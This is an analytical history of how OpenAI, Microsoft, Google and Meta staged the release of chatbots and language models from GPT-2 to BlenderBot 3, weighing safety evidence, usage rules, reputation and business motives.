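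Terrorism and extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and these produced ideologically consistent propaganda. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or more. The difference matters because most text online is written by people. If 10 of every 1,000 posts come from GPT-2 and the detector gets 5% of each kind wrong, it will catch nine or ten of the fakes but also wrongly flag about 50 posts written by people.

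OpenAI had some control over this outside research. Under its standard agreement, partners had to show OpenAI a manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher and could not publish without its approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. This was a sensible precaution with a withheld model, but it meant that the partners were not fully independent judges. The Middlebury results suggest that the agreement did not stop partners from publishing unfavorable findings.

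### What ended the hold

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia, the chip company, had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, but nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, students at Brown University, published a similar model, partly to show that others could do it. After talking to other researchers, Connor Leahy, the student in Munich, had dropped his plan to publish a copy. By November other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2.

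OpenAI said it based its final decision mostly on the evidence. It had seen no strong signs of misuse and many useful applications, from code completion to writing aids, and the largest model was only slightly more convincing than the one before. But the evidence also included working propaganda models and an inadequate detector. In August, OpenAI had written that research on how convincing people found synthetic text made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. The same report could also have been used to justify withholding the model for another year.

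The replications better explain why OpenAI did not hold back the full model. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, since motivated people could reproduce the results whatever OpenAI did. If OpenAI had caught spammers using the 774-million-parameter version in October, it could have postponed the full release, but the spammers could have downloaded the Brown students' model instead.

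But the Brown release did not trigger the decision by itself. OpenAI had already written in August that it planned to release the full model "in a few months" unless a partner's findings or malicious use changed its mind. It knew about the private copies by then. Most likely, OpenAI had always meant to delay the release temporarily, the replications roughly determined how long it could do so, and the evidence gave it no strong reason to try to wait longer.

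A leak can shorten the time further. Solaiman noted in 2023 that Stability AI had planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the model's files. Someone leaked the files 12 days after the service opened.

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's danger to get publicity. The February announcement made the charge more plausible, because it showed hand-picked samples and ended its discussion of the risks by inviting readers to apply for jobs. OpenAI acknowledged choosing the samples but considered them fairly representative. It described withholding the model as an experiment in responsible disclosure and, by November, as a test case for the developers of more powerful models. OpenAI spent nine months on monitoring and legal negotiation, which suggests that its concern was real, though it may also have enjoyed the attention. Solaiman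 and colleagues believed that press coverage had started the forum talk about misuse.

### DialoGPT, a chatbot without its last part

In November 2019, the month OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2, Microsoft published DialoGPT, a conversational model built on the same design. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) describe training it on 147 million Reddit exchanges, after removing replies that contained phrases on a blocklist and excluding many forums likely to be offensive. Judges who saw a DialoGPT reply beside a person's reply, and were asked which was more likely to be human, chose the person's 50% of the time and DialoGPT's 45%.

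Microsoft released the trained model and its training code but withheld the decoder, the program that uses the model's scores to pick each token of a reply. Zhang and colleagues used a decoder that picked at random from the highest-scoring tokens. In their most elaborate version, it wrote 16 candidate replies, and a second model measured how easily the user's message could be predicted from each one. The decoder kept the reply that best predicted the message, which filtered out bland answers that could follow almost anything.

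Microsoft's DialoGPT team explained in a footnote that it could not release its decoder code because of "occasional toxic outputs". Elsewhere the team wrote that the "onus" of building a decoder lay with the user. It also warned that DialoGPT might agree with unethical or offensive statements, and said that nobody should take offensive output to reflect Microsoft's views.

Releasing DialoGPT unfinished changed who was answerable for a bad reply. Microsoft had built Tay, run it and posted its tweets from its own account. With DialoGPT, somebody else had to complete the program, decide how it chose its words and release it to the public. If the resulting chatbot praised Hitler, Microsoft could point out that it had never released a working chatbot.

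Leaving out the decoder did much less to protect people who might talk to the resulting chatbot. A simple decoder is a short, standard piece of code, and Zhang and colleagues called the package easy to deploy. They also ran a demonstration with toxicity controls, but only for people they invited, while anyone could download the model without the controls. They argued that other researchers needed the model to study these failures, and an unfiltered model is more useful for that purpose.

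### GPT-3 by application only

Neither company could take back a model once people had downloaded it. OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-3 by offering it, from June 2020, through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's servers and receive a continuation. Customers never receive a copy of the model, so OpenAI can cut off their access at any time.

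OpenAI said it chose this arrangement partly for safety, but also because selling access would pay for its research and because the models were too large and expensive for most people to run. Since restricting access protected its business as well as the public, the decision is weak evidence of how much money OpenAI would have given up for safety alone.

Customers first joined a waiting list for permission to experiment, then had to submit any application for OpenAI's review before opening it to the public. OpenAI asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it and what the developer planned to do about misuse. It was most suspicious of software that let people generate large amounts of text from any instruction. Developers could improve their chances of approval by limiting subjects or the length of replies, filtering the output, monitoring use or having a person check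 the results.

In *Exploring GPT-3*, Tingiris (2021) advised developers to read the guidelines before investing much time, since OpenAI decided case by case. His example was a program that answered questions from a prepared file. *Addressing potential approval issues*, a section of the same Packt handbook, classed the program as "Almost-always approvable" under the guidelines because its scope was so narrow.

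### The rules for chatbots

OpenAI set strict limits on open-ended chatbots. According to guidelines that a developer copied into *Safety guidance*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, the company occasionally approved bots for social conversation if they had "extremely strong controls on limited topics/response-types". For example, a developer might show that the bot could reliably keep to a fixed list of subjects. OpenAI did not encourage such applications. It held "general friendship bots" with open-ended topics to the same very high standard, and prohibited flirtatious, romantic and sexual chatbots.

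The developer was quoting the text because an OpenAI employee had just told him that open-ended chatbots were "a disallowed use case". The employee explained that the bar was high because such a bot had to be incapable of harmful or unsafe conversation. Another forum answer, in *Is it allowed if I use the API*, was a plain no, because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it or ask it for medical or legal advice. The written rule left an opening for bots that reliably kept to a list of subjects, but it was hardly usable because such a bot is no longer open-ended.

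Some developers thought the rules arbitrary. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, another forum discussion, one complained that a change had ruled out his product halfway through development. A reply listed dangers such as wrong answers in a medical emergency, encouragement of self-harm and incitement to violence. He answered that a character in a game would not mislead anyone about a medical emergency, and that OpenAI banned romantic replies only to avoid bad publicity. The list did not mention romance, which supports his point, but the worry about attachment is a reason for the ban. A second developer described asking a GPT-3 test bot with no content filter whether it was racist to use a particular racist word, and getting the reply that it was not.

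### The end of Samantha

Jason Rohrer, a game designer, opened the website Project December in the summer of 2020, using a borrowed test account for GPT-3. He told DevNews, a podcast for programmers, that the site turned the model's text completion into a conversation. Visitors could talk to ready-made characters or write their own. The best-known character was Samantha, a warm and curious companion that Rohrer named after the AI assistant in the film *Her*.

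In September 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian, paid US$5 for a chatbot account. His fiancée, Jessica Pereira, had died of a liver disease in 2012. According to Newshub's *Man creates $5 AI bot to chat with dead fiancee* (2021), he supplied her old Facebook and text messages, and the chatbot imitated her.

When OpenAI learned of the project, it told Rohrer to either restrict it to prevent possible misuse or shut it down, Futurism reported. According to NDTV, OpenAI also asked him to add an automated monitoring tool, and he refused. On 1 September 2021 Rohrer tweeted that he had received "Samantha's death sentence" by email, and called OpenAI's staff unimaginative and uncurious.

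Samantha clearly fell short of the guidelines. It was a general friendship bot, so it had to meet the very high standard. Developers usually met that standard by limiting conversation to certain subjects, but Project December let customers invent any character they wanted. Monitoring might have made up for some of that freedom, but Rohrer refused it. Barbeau's conversations were also a clear example of the attachment that OpenAI's forum had warned about, whatever comfort he took from them.

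A writer for The Next Web (2021) sided with OpenAI for a different reason, calling the project "snake oil". The better argument for Rohrer is that OpenAI acted on what Samantha might do, whereas Microsoft had withdrawn Tay over tweets that anyone could read. OpenAI's rules required a chatbot to have certain controls, so a bot without them broke the rules even if all its conversations so far had been harmless. OpenAI was also inconsistent about open-ended use. It had let the game AI Dungeon run on GPT-3, although players could steer it to any subject.

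The case also exposed a gap in OpenAI's review process, which was meant to check applications before they went live. Project December had been open to paying strangers for about a year. OpenAI could still shut it down because OpenAI controlled the servers, which would not have been possible with a chatbot that someone had built on GPT-2.

OpenAI still had a rule of this kind in January 2024. It barred chatbots devoted to "fostering romantic companionship" from its store for customised versions of ChatGPT, according to Open Terms Archive's *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, contain no general ban on companion chatbots.

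### How OpenAI opened the gate

On 18 November 2021, eleven weeks after Rohrer's tweet, OpenAI ended the waiting list. Developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately. By March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were already using GPT-3, in more than 300 applications, according to VentureBeat.

OpenAI (2021) wrote that progress with its safeguards had made it possible to remove the waiting list. It cited new models that followed instructions better, a more truthful way of answering questions, a free content filter, and its ability to review applications before launch and monitor them afterwards. It gave no figures for how well any of these worked, or how well they had needed to work before it could remove the list. It also said it was prohibiting adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

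Experience had also changed OpenAI's view of the risks. It later wrote that it had first prepared for dangers such as political disinformation, the central fear about GPT-2. It also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and users who acted out racist fantasies, both less prominent in its early assessments. A waiting list does little to prevent that kind of abuse, because an applicant can describe a harmless plan and do something else later, but monitoring is more likely to catch it.

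After OpenAI ended the waiting list, developers still needed its approval before launching a chatbot. About a year later, on 25 October 2022, OpenAI began letting developers who complied with its policies launch without waiting for approval, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications. Three weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, its own open-ended chatbot.

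## 2020 to 2022: Google builds Meena and LaMDA and declines to release them

While OpenAI was letting approved developers build on GPT-3, Google was withholding a chatbot that had beaten every rival in its researchers' tests. Apart from paid testers, nobody outside Google could talk to it until August 2022. By then Google had turned down several requests from its own staff to give the public access, and the two researchers who had pushed hardest for access had left to start a company.

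### Meena and the score its makers invented

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's video site YouTube, began the chatbot as a side project in about 2018. Google encouraged staff to spend a fifth of their time on projects they chose themselves. Noam Shazeer, a senior researcher who later joined him, told the podcast No Priors (*Your AI Friends Have Awoken*, 2023) that De Freitas begged colleagues for their share of Google's computing time and recruited many helpers who ignored their day jobs.

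Meena, which Adiwardana and colleagues described publicly in January 2020, had 2.6 billion parameters, 1.7 times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 8.5 times as much text. To compare it with other chatbots, they created the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA). Judges decide whether each reply makes sense in context and, if it does, whether it is specific to that context. A reply that makes no sense is counted as unspecific. In response to "I love tennis", "That's nice" makes sense but would suit many other remarks, whereas a reply about Roger Federer is specific.

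The score is the average of the two percentages. When people talked to each other, judges found 97% of their replies sensible and 75% specific:

SSA = (97 + 75) / 2 = 86%

To show why specificity matters, the team wrote a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges rated 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for Microsoft's DialoGPT, but rated none of its replies specific. Its SSA, the average of the two percentages, was 35%, while DialoGPT's was 51%.

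Meena scored 79%, ahead of Mitsuku and Cleverbot, which both scored 56%, and XiaoIce, which scored 31%. The team warned that the comparison was unfair to XiaoIce because Microsoft had built it to keep people coming back. Meena's basic version had scored 72%, and about a third of its conversations became repetitive towards the end. In one, it told the user five times that it would love to go to Japan. Most of the improvement over the basic version came from a rule that removed repetitive replies.

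SSA does not measure safety, since a reply can be sensible and specific but still offensive. The team never encouraged testers to provoke Meena, and a filter removed candidate replies that looked sensitive or toxic. The 79% score therefore did not show how Meena would respond to people like those who had attacked Tay.

The team also found that perplexity, which is easy to compute, predicted a model's SSA score. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and is roughly the number of options it is choosing between. Across different versions of Meena, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA, with lower perplexity corresponding to a higher score. Google could therefore expect to make its chatbot more human-like by making it better at predicting text, which it knew how to do with more data and bigger models, but the team had no comparable method for making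 Meena safe.

Google announced Meena on 28 January 2020 in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*. In it, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that Google was not releasing a research demo for now because of the challenges of safety and bias. They said it was considering whether to release the trained model's files and might do so within months, but it never released them.

It was odd for Google to rule out the demo but not the release of Meena's files, since it could have withdrawn a demo but not files that others already had. The files were the greater danger if Google was mainly worried about what strangers might do with Meena, though the demo was riskier if the main concern was what a chatbot on a Google website might say. Microsoft had made a similar choice two months earlier, when it published DialoGPT's files without the part needed to make it a working chatbot.

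### How LaMDA produced a reply

At Google's annual conference in May 2021, chief executive Sundar Pichai played two recorded conversations with Meena's successor, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). LaMDA answered questions as if it were Pluto in the first and a paper aeroplane in the second. According to Fox Business, researchers had prepared the recordings only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai.

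Thoppilan and colleagues published LaMDA's design in January 2022. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and produced each reply in four steps.

It began by generating several candidate replies. At each point the model chose at random among the likelier tokens, so the candidates differed.

The same model then scored the candidates for safety. Researchers had trained it on replies, each followed by the word "unsafe" and a 1 or a 0 assigned by human raters. To score a new reply, the system added the word "unsafe" and checked the probability the model gave each digit. It discarded any candidate whose safety score fell below a cut-off, which Google could adjust for different products.

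The system next checked LaMDA's draft reply against outside sources. The model could write a query instead of answering the user, and the system sent that query to a search tool, a calculator and a translator. The model then used the results to write another query or revise its reply. In one example, a member of the team asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. LaMDA's draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, whose career was nearly over before her first solo exhibitions. Two searches turned up no support for this. In the final reply, LaMDA replaced the claim with one that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement, and included a link.

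Finally, the system ranked the surviving candidates for quality by adding up three probabilities, with the first counting triple:

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose one candidate reply has probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another has 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5. The first scores 3.3 and the second 3.5, so the user sees the second, which is livelier but a little less likely to make sense. If the second reply's probability of making sense fell to 0.6, it would score 3.2 and the user would see the first instead.

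To teach the model what counted as unsafe, the researchers collected 8,000 conversations with it. They asked some participants to provoke it, and had other people rate its replies against rules derived from Google's AI Principles, the ethical standards the company had announced in 2018. The rules banned obvious dangers such as encouraging self-harm or hatred, but also medical and financial advice, opinions likely to cause strong disagreement, and anything readers could take as support for or opposition to a political candidate.

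### LaMDA's scores

The table shows the percentage of replies that raters judged to have each quality. "Grounded" applies only to replies that made factual claims and means that a reliable source supported those claims.

| Quality | 2 billion parameters, no extra training | 137 billion parameters, no extra training | 137 billion parameters, full LaMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 76.6 | 80.2 | 92.3 |
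| Specific | 46.5 | 49.8 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 10.8 | 15.8 | 25.7 |
| Safe | 84.8 | 88.0 | 95.2 |
| Grounded | 45.0 | 57.9 | 73.2 |

Thoppilan and colleagues also had crowdworkers reply to a sample of the same messages, and plotted their scores without giving the figures. LaMDA beat the crowdworkers on interestingness and came close to them on several other measures, but was still far behind on safety and groundedness. The interestingness result may overstate LaMDA's ability, because the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to write brilliant replies.

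Making the model 68 times bigger raised its safety score by only 3.2 points, while the extra training added another 7.2. With that training, even the version with 2 billion parameters scored 93.8% for safety, well above the larger model without it. The researchers had expected this, because a bigger base model imitates its training text better, including the unsafe remarks. They also wrote that size alone did little for groundedness, but their figures support that less well, since size added 12.9 points and the extra training added 15.3.

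A safety score of 95.2% means that about 70 of the 1,458 test replies broke the rules. The test was difficult by design, using messages from people trying to provoke the model. The Google Assistant, which answers spoken questions on phones and home speakers, had more than 500 million users a month. If one in a hundred of them had sent LaMDA a single provocative message each month, the same failure rate would have produced about 240,000 unsafe replies. Many of those might have been trivial, since the raters' yes-or-no scale counted a stray piece of health advice the same as a slur. Others would have been serious, and would have spread widely because they came from Google.

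Invented facts were a more common problem. Even when LaMDA could use its search tool, more than a quarter of its factual replies contained claims that no reliable source supported. In one conversation it correctly told a user that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had never landed on the Moon, but a few messages later it said he had brought back samples of Moon rock.

Thoppilan and colleagues called their method a recipe that might eventually lead to versions of LaMDA fit for use in products, but did not claim that it was ready for the public. They admitted that most of their testers found common faults but missed rare ones, and they didn't name a score that would be good enough.

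### The requests Google refused

Long before those scores appeared, De Freitas and Shazeer wanted people outside Google to use the chatbot. According to Fox Business, they asked Google to give outside researchers access to it, tried to have it built into the Assistant, and later asked for a public demo. They told colleagues that chatbots like theirs would transform how people searched the internet.

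They began looking for ways to put the chatbot into the Assistant as early as 2020. This request got furthest. The Assistant team ran experiments in which LaMDA answered users' questions, but executives would not turn the work into a public demo.

The accounts attribute the refusals to "executives" and "leadership" without naming anyone. On at least one occasion, the executives said that the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The only named source for that reason is Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who worked on the chatbot only until 2020, so he can speak about the refusal to release Meena but not about later decisions on LaMDA. Google's spokesman gave a somewhat different reason, saying that a research prototype is a long way from a reliable product that people can safely use every day.

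In late 2020 Timnit Gebru of Google's Ethical AI team said the company had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and then complaining about it in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. In May 2021 it promised to double the size of its AI ethics group, and a week later Pichai presented LaMDA at the conference. The LaMDA paper, which came out in January 2022, cited many works on bias in language models, including one Gebru had co-written about the models' dangers.

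The dispute made Google's position awkward, because it had attacked a paper about the risks of large language models while citing some of the same risks as a reason to withhold one. If something went wrong with LaMDA, critics could also point out that Google had just lost one of the best-known people who had warned about such programs.

By 2021 De Freitas and Shazeer were preparing to leave Google. Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but would not promise to release it. They left late that year and incorporated Character Technologies in November. Its chatbots play characters that users choose or invent.

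### The engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, another Google engineer, publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient. He said it could think and feel like a child of seven to nine, and published some of his conversations with it. Google put him on leave, then fired him in July for violating its security policies, as Robison (2022) reported in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says ‘broken’ Google Voice assistant proves that A.I. isn’t sentient*. That September Pichai told a conference that LaMDA was not sentient "by any stretch of the imagination".

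LaMDA's statements about its feelings were weak evidence, because it would readily speak as almost anything. Thoppilan and colleagues had given it a single opening line introducing itself as Mount Everest, and crowdworkers judged that 91% of its messages then stayed in character. When a user asked why it used so many exclamation marks, LaMDA replied, as Everest, that it was extremely excited when people visited. A program that will claim a mountain's excitement may well also claim to have feelings when someone asks about its inner life. The conversations therefore gave Lemoine little reason to think that LaMDA was sentient, though this doesn't settle whether an AI system could be.

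Unlike Tay, which had embarrassed Microsoft by insulting people, LaMDA embarrassed Google by being persuasive. LaMDA's safety score could not detect this kind of failure, because a friendly conversation about the chatbot's feelings would have broken none of the researchers' rules. Five months before Lemoine went public, the researchers had warned that people might attribute a personality to such systems even when they knew they were talking to a machine.

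Lemoine later told Fox Business that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, but decided against it after his views began causing controversy inside the company. The timing is possible, because the internal argument came before his public claim. But he is the only source, he was speaking after Google had fired him, and his story makes him the cause of a major decision. At that conference, Google also announced a way for the public to try LaMDA, so if he is right, the version it dropped was probably less restricted.

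### A chatbot that would only talk about dogs

Google announced an app called AI Test Kitchen. According to 9to5Google, Pichai warned on stage that the app might produce offensive text, and Google planned to admit a few groups of people at a time. In August 2022, Google began admitting small groups of Android users in the United States, as Engadget reported in *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*. By October, people in New Zealand could register.

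Google's AI Test Kitchen app offered three ways to use LaMDA. In "Imagine It", the user named a place, LaMDA described it, and the user picked from a few questions the app suggested. In "List It", the user gave a goal and LaMDA divided it into smaller tasks. Only "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)" resembled a chatbot. It allowed open-ended conversation about "dogs and only dogs", in the words of ETCentric's *Google Debuts AI Test Kitchen, LaMDA Language Generator*. Users could rate the replies.

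Google (2022) said its chatbot demos "aren't finished products". ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing* noted that Google was being more restrictive than Meta, which had just put its own chatbot online.

Microsoft's chatbot Zo had a list of subjects to avoid, whereas Google allowed only one subject, dogs. Google's approach is much easier to enforce, because the developer only has to recognise when a conversation is no longer about dogs, rather than anticipate every way it could go wrong. OpenAI had similarly said that it might approve other developers' chatbots if they had very strong limits on their subjects.

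The limits also made the app a poor test of the product De Freitas and Shazeer had wanted to launch. Google could learn whether LaMDA stayed on the subject and whether people liked its replies, but not what people would ask a chatbot that would discuss anything, or how much they would want one.

### What Shazeer, Brin and Pichai said later

Three people who knew the company well have since explained publicly why Google held back. All three spoke after ChatGPT succeeded, so they knew what Google had lost by being cautious.

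In 2023, Shazeer told No Priors that his guess was that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything", and that Google had weighed what it could lose against what it could gain. He was blunter a few months later in an interview with a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Shazeer and Wang (2023), *Universally Accessible Intelligence*, where he said that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". He was promoting his start-up at the time, and both interviewers had a financial interest in it. The claim that large companies can't launch such products is also a good argument for investing in small ones. But Shazeer had asked Google for a release himself and heard its answer. He also told No Priors that he had left Google before the Lemoine affair, so he can only give first-hand evidence up to 2021.

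Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google and sits on Alphabet's board, treated the caution as a mistake. In a talk to Stanford students, Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he said Google had "messed up" by investing too little after its researchers published the transformer, the design behind LaMDA and GPT, in 2017. He said it had also been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", and he praised OpenAI for going ahead. The admission is more credible because it made Google look bad, although by December 2025 Google had largely caught up and risked little by making it.

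Pichai defended the decision on the business podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026. He described LaMDA as an early version of ChatGPT and said Google had been working out how to release it. The company had restricted AI Test Kitchen, he said, because it had no version that had fully gone through RLHF, OpenAI's method of training on people's ratings. The version he had seen was "a lot more toxic", and Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". He added that years of work on search had perhaps given the company a higher standard for product quality.

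Brin and Pichai disagree about whether Google could have released LaMDA. Brin says fear held the company back, while Pichai says the problem was the model, which he called "toxic". That word seems strong, since by January 2022 the full LaMDA gave safe replies to 95% of messages that people had written to provoke it. But its safety depended heavily on a filter that discarded bad candidate replies, and the researchers warned their testers that they would be talking to a version without the filter. If Pichai saw a similar version, its replies could have been much worse than the published score suggests.

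The lack of RLHF is a weaker excuse. Google had thousands of rated conversations and a model trained to predict the ratings, which are two of the main ingredients of RLHF, but it had not taken the last step of using those predictions to adjust the chatbot directly. That was at least partly a choice about where to put effort, and Brin says Google put in too little. The lack of RLHF also can't explain why Google refused to release Meena in 2020, when OpenAI had not yet applied RLHF to GPT-3 either.

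Shazeer and Pichai also give different impressions of how close Google came to a release. Pichai recalls that Google was looking for a way to launch. But in 2021 he would not promise a release to the two people he most needed to keep, even though doing so might have persuaded them to stay. The accounts may describe different years, since by May 2022 Google was at least willing to announce a demo.

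### Which explanation fits best

The least flattering explanation is that Google was protecting its search business. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion of revenue in 2022, and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on links. Current and former employees told Fox Business that executives worried public demos might hurt both the search business and the company's reputation. But these sources were anonymous, and the executives may only have worried that a bad chatbot would make people trust Google less. None of the three later accounts mentions lost advertising, although Brin and Pichai would have had good reason to leave it out.

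The pattern of refusals is stronger evidence against the explanation that Google was protecting its revenue. Letting a few university researchers study Meena would not have cost Google any advertising revenue, but it refused. Since early 2022 it had also been running internal demonstrations of search products that included answers from models like LaMDA, which a company trying to keep chatbots away from search would not do. Fear for its revenue may have made Google slower to launch a product, but it can't explain all the refusals.

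The evidence better supports product quality as Google's reason for withholding LaMDA. LaMDA invented facts, and Google's search business depended on giving people reliable answers. Google's spokesman and Pichai both cited this standard. But Google did not apply the standard consistently. In September 2022 Pichai said that anyone who talked to the Google Assistant could "see how broken it is in certain cases", and hundreds of millions of people were using it. A quality standard is also a poor reason to refuse a research demo, because people don't expect a demo to work perfectly. Google could release something unfinished if it said so, as it did with AI Test Kitchen.

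There is unusually good evidence that safety and fairness rules were a reason Google withheld its chatbots. Google cited safety and bias in January 2020, and Nemade later confirmed on the record that executives had used the company's AI Principles to reject a limited release. The LaMDA scores show that the concern was justified. But although Google measured safety carefully, it never said what score would be high enough for a release, so it could have used the same rules to justify a refusal at 88% or at 95%. When it began testing its chatbot Bard in early 2023, it acknowledged that Bard wasn't perfect. The reason it gave for letting testers in anyway was the excitement about the technology, which has no bearing on whether a chatbot is safe.

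Concern for its reputation fits the most of Google's decisions. It explains why Google ruled out a Meena demo before it ruled out releasing the files, why it refused researchers who might have published embarrassing replies, and why the first public version talked about dogs. Google did not hesitate to use language models for tasks that produced no text for the public to see. Pichai told Cheeky Pint that Google used transformers in search straight away, to help it understand queries and web pages.

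Two later accounts also point to brand risk. Shazeer named it explicitly, and Brin described much the same fear when he said that chatbots "say dumb things."

Safety and reputation are hard to separate, because a reply that harms a user usually embarrasses the company too. LaMDA's safety rules covered both, with a ban on encouraging self-harm, which protects users, and a ban on opinions likely to cause strong disagreement, which protects Google at least as much. The people who wrote and applied the rules may have been sincerely concerned with safety, while executives may have backed them because the rules also kept Google out of trouble. If so, the rules were secure only while releasing LaMDA looked riskier for the company than withholding it.

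## August to November 2022: Meta keeps BlenderBot 3 online and withdraws Galactica

In August 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that would discuss almost anything, to all adults in the United States. The same month, Google began letting small groups of people talk to LaMDA about dogs. Within days of its launch, BlenderBot 3 was repeating antisemitic stereotypes, but Meta kept it online. In November, Meta launched Galactica, a model that wrote scientific text, and closed its public demo after about two days.

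### How BlenderBot 3 worked

Meta had released a new BlenderBot every year since 2020, according to Fortune (2022). The first version combined empathy, knowledge and personality in one chatbot, and BlenderBot 2 added long-term memory and web search (SiliconANGLE, *Meta AI unveils BlenderBot 3, an advanced chatbot that learns from interactions*, 2022). For BlenderBot 3, Shuster and colleagues started with OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model that Meta had already shared with researchers, and trained it further on conversations.

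When a user sends a message, BlenderBot 3 first decides whether to search the web and whether to consult its memory. To search, it writes a query, sends it to the search engine Mojeek and copies a relevant passage from the results word for word, which the researchers hoped would reduce hallucination. It then writes a reply based on that passage. It also keeps notes on what the user tells it. If someone writes "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!", it might store "I have a black cat." One model does all these jobs except the search itself, and a code in its input determines which job it does.

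Crowdworkers judged 46% of BlenderBot 3's replies knowledgeable, compared with 23% for BlenderBot 2. Meta's researchers also used questions about recent news to compare BlenderBot 3 with a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Judges found BlenderBot 3 more up to date in 82% of the comparisons, but they found GPT-3 more sensible in 57%.

### The checks around the model

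Meta wanted the public to help improve the chatbot, as Microsoft had with Tay. It planned to collect conversations, filter out the malicious ones and train later versions in batches, so BlenderBot 3 did not retrain itself as people talked to it. In a test where half the users were trolls, ordinary training produced a model that made errors 31% of the time. The best filtering method reduced that to 12%, mainly by judging each user's whole record instead of individual messages.

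A classifier (a program trained to sort text into safe and unsafe) and a keyword filter each checked the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If either found a problem, the chatbot changed the subject. It also had prepared messages for subjects such as self-harm and covid.

The model needed these checks. Before adding them, the researchers sent it several kinds of messages and used automatic tools to examine its replies. When the messages were harmless, the tools flagged 1.1% of its replies, a lower rate than for the older and smaller models. When the messages were offensive and designed to provoke it, the tools flagged 28%, compared with 22% for a version with 3 billion parameters and 16% for the original BlenderBot.

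Users of BlenderBot 3 had to be over 18 and in the United States. According to the launch post by Shuster and colleagues, users also had to acknowledge that the chatbot was for research and entertainment and could make untrue or offensive statements, and they had to promise not to deliberately provoke offensive statements.

Meta let anyone download the two smaller versions of BlenderBot 3, with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, but researchers and institutions had to apply for the largest. Shuster and colleagues expected the potential for misuse to grow with model size. OpenAI had used the same reasoning for GPT-2. Shuster and colleagues said they had followed the 2021 safety framework by Dinan and colleagues, but they did not say what rate of offensive replies would have stopped the launch.

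### The first weekend and the published rates

Meta launched the BlenderBot 3 demo on Friday 5 August 2022. By Monday, the chatbot had repeated Jewish stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president, according to *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022).

Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, responded the same day. She called the offensive replies painful to see, but said that public demos were necessary for building robust chatbots. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. In feedback covering 260,000 of the chatbot's messages, users had flagged 0.11% as inappropriate (about 290 messages in three days), 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. At launch, Meta had reported a rate of 0.16% for inappropriate replies, based on a trial of 9,197 messages.

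These figures depended on users choosing to complain. Only a quarter of participants gave feedback, and someone who deliberately gets a chatbot to use a slur is unlikely to report it. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues later reported a better measurement, for which they paid crowdworkers to assess conversations from the demo. About 30% of participants had been hostile to the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. The crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in conversations with those participants, compared with 0.6% in the others.

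If both groups received equal numbers of replies per person, the overall rate was about 1.1%, ten times the figure Pineau published. Xu and colleagues released 353,000 conversations containing about 6.2 million messages. If the chatbot wrote half of those, it produced roughly 35,000 inappropriate replies. Crowdworkers may judge replies more strictly than users do, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But the early figures counted only the replies people reported, so they could not show how often the chatbot offended people.

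Still, later work supports Meta's argument for keeping BlenderBot 3 online. Meta had said that conversations with paid testers could not match the variety of real ones, and that it would share what it collected. The demo supplied more than 40 times as many conversations as the 8,000 Google had used to teach LaMDA what was unsafe, and Meta released them to other researchers. Xu and colleagues trained an updated chatbot on them. Evaluators rated 94.4% of its replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and it was safer in difficult conversations.

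### Did safety make it boring?

In January 2023 Yann LeCun blamed the public's lukewarm response to BlenderBot 3 on Meta being "overly careful about content moderation", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. ChatGPT, by contrast, would write a prayer for a rabbi to deliver to Congress.

His explanation has some support from before ChatGPT existed. In the launch post, Meta warned that avoiding sensitive subjects could make the chatbot's replies seem off-topic or less engaging, but said long-term safety was worth that sacrifice. In August 2022, crowdworkers reviewed replies from the demo's 3-billion-parameter version and marked 73% of those they disliked as off-topic or ignoring the user. The researchers did not determine how many of these replies resulted from the safety checks.

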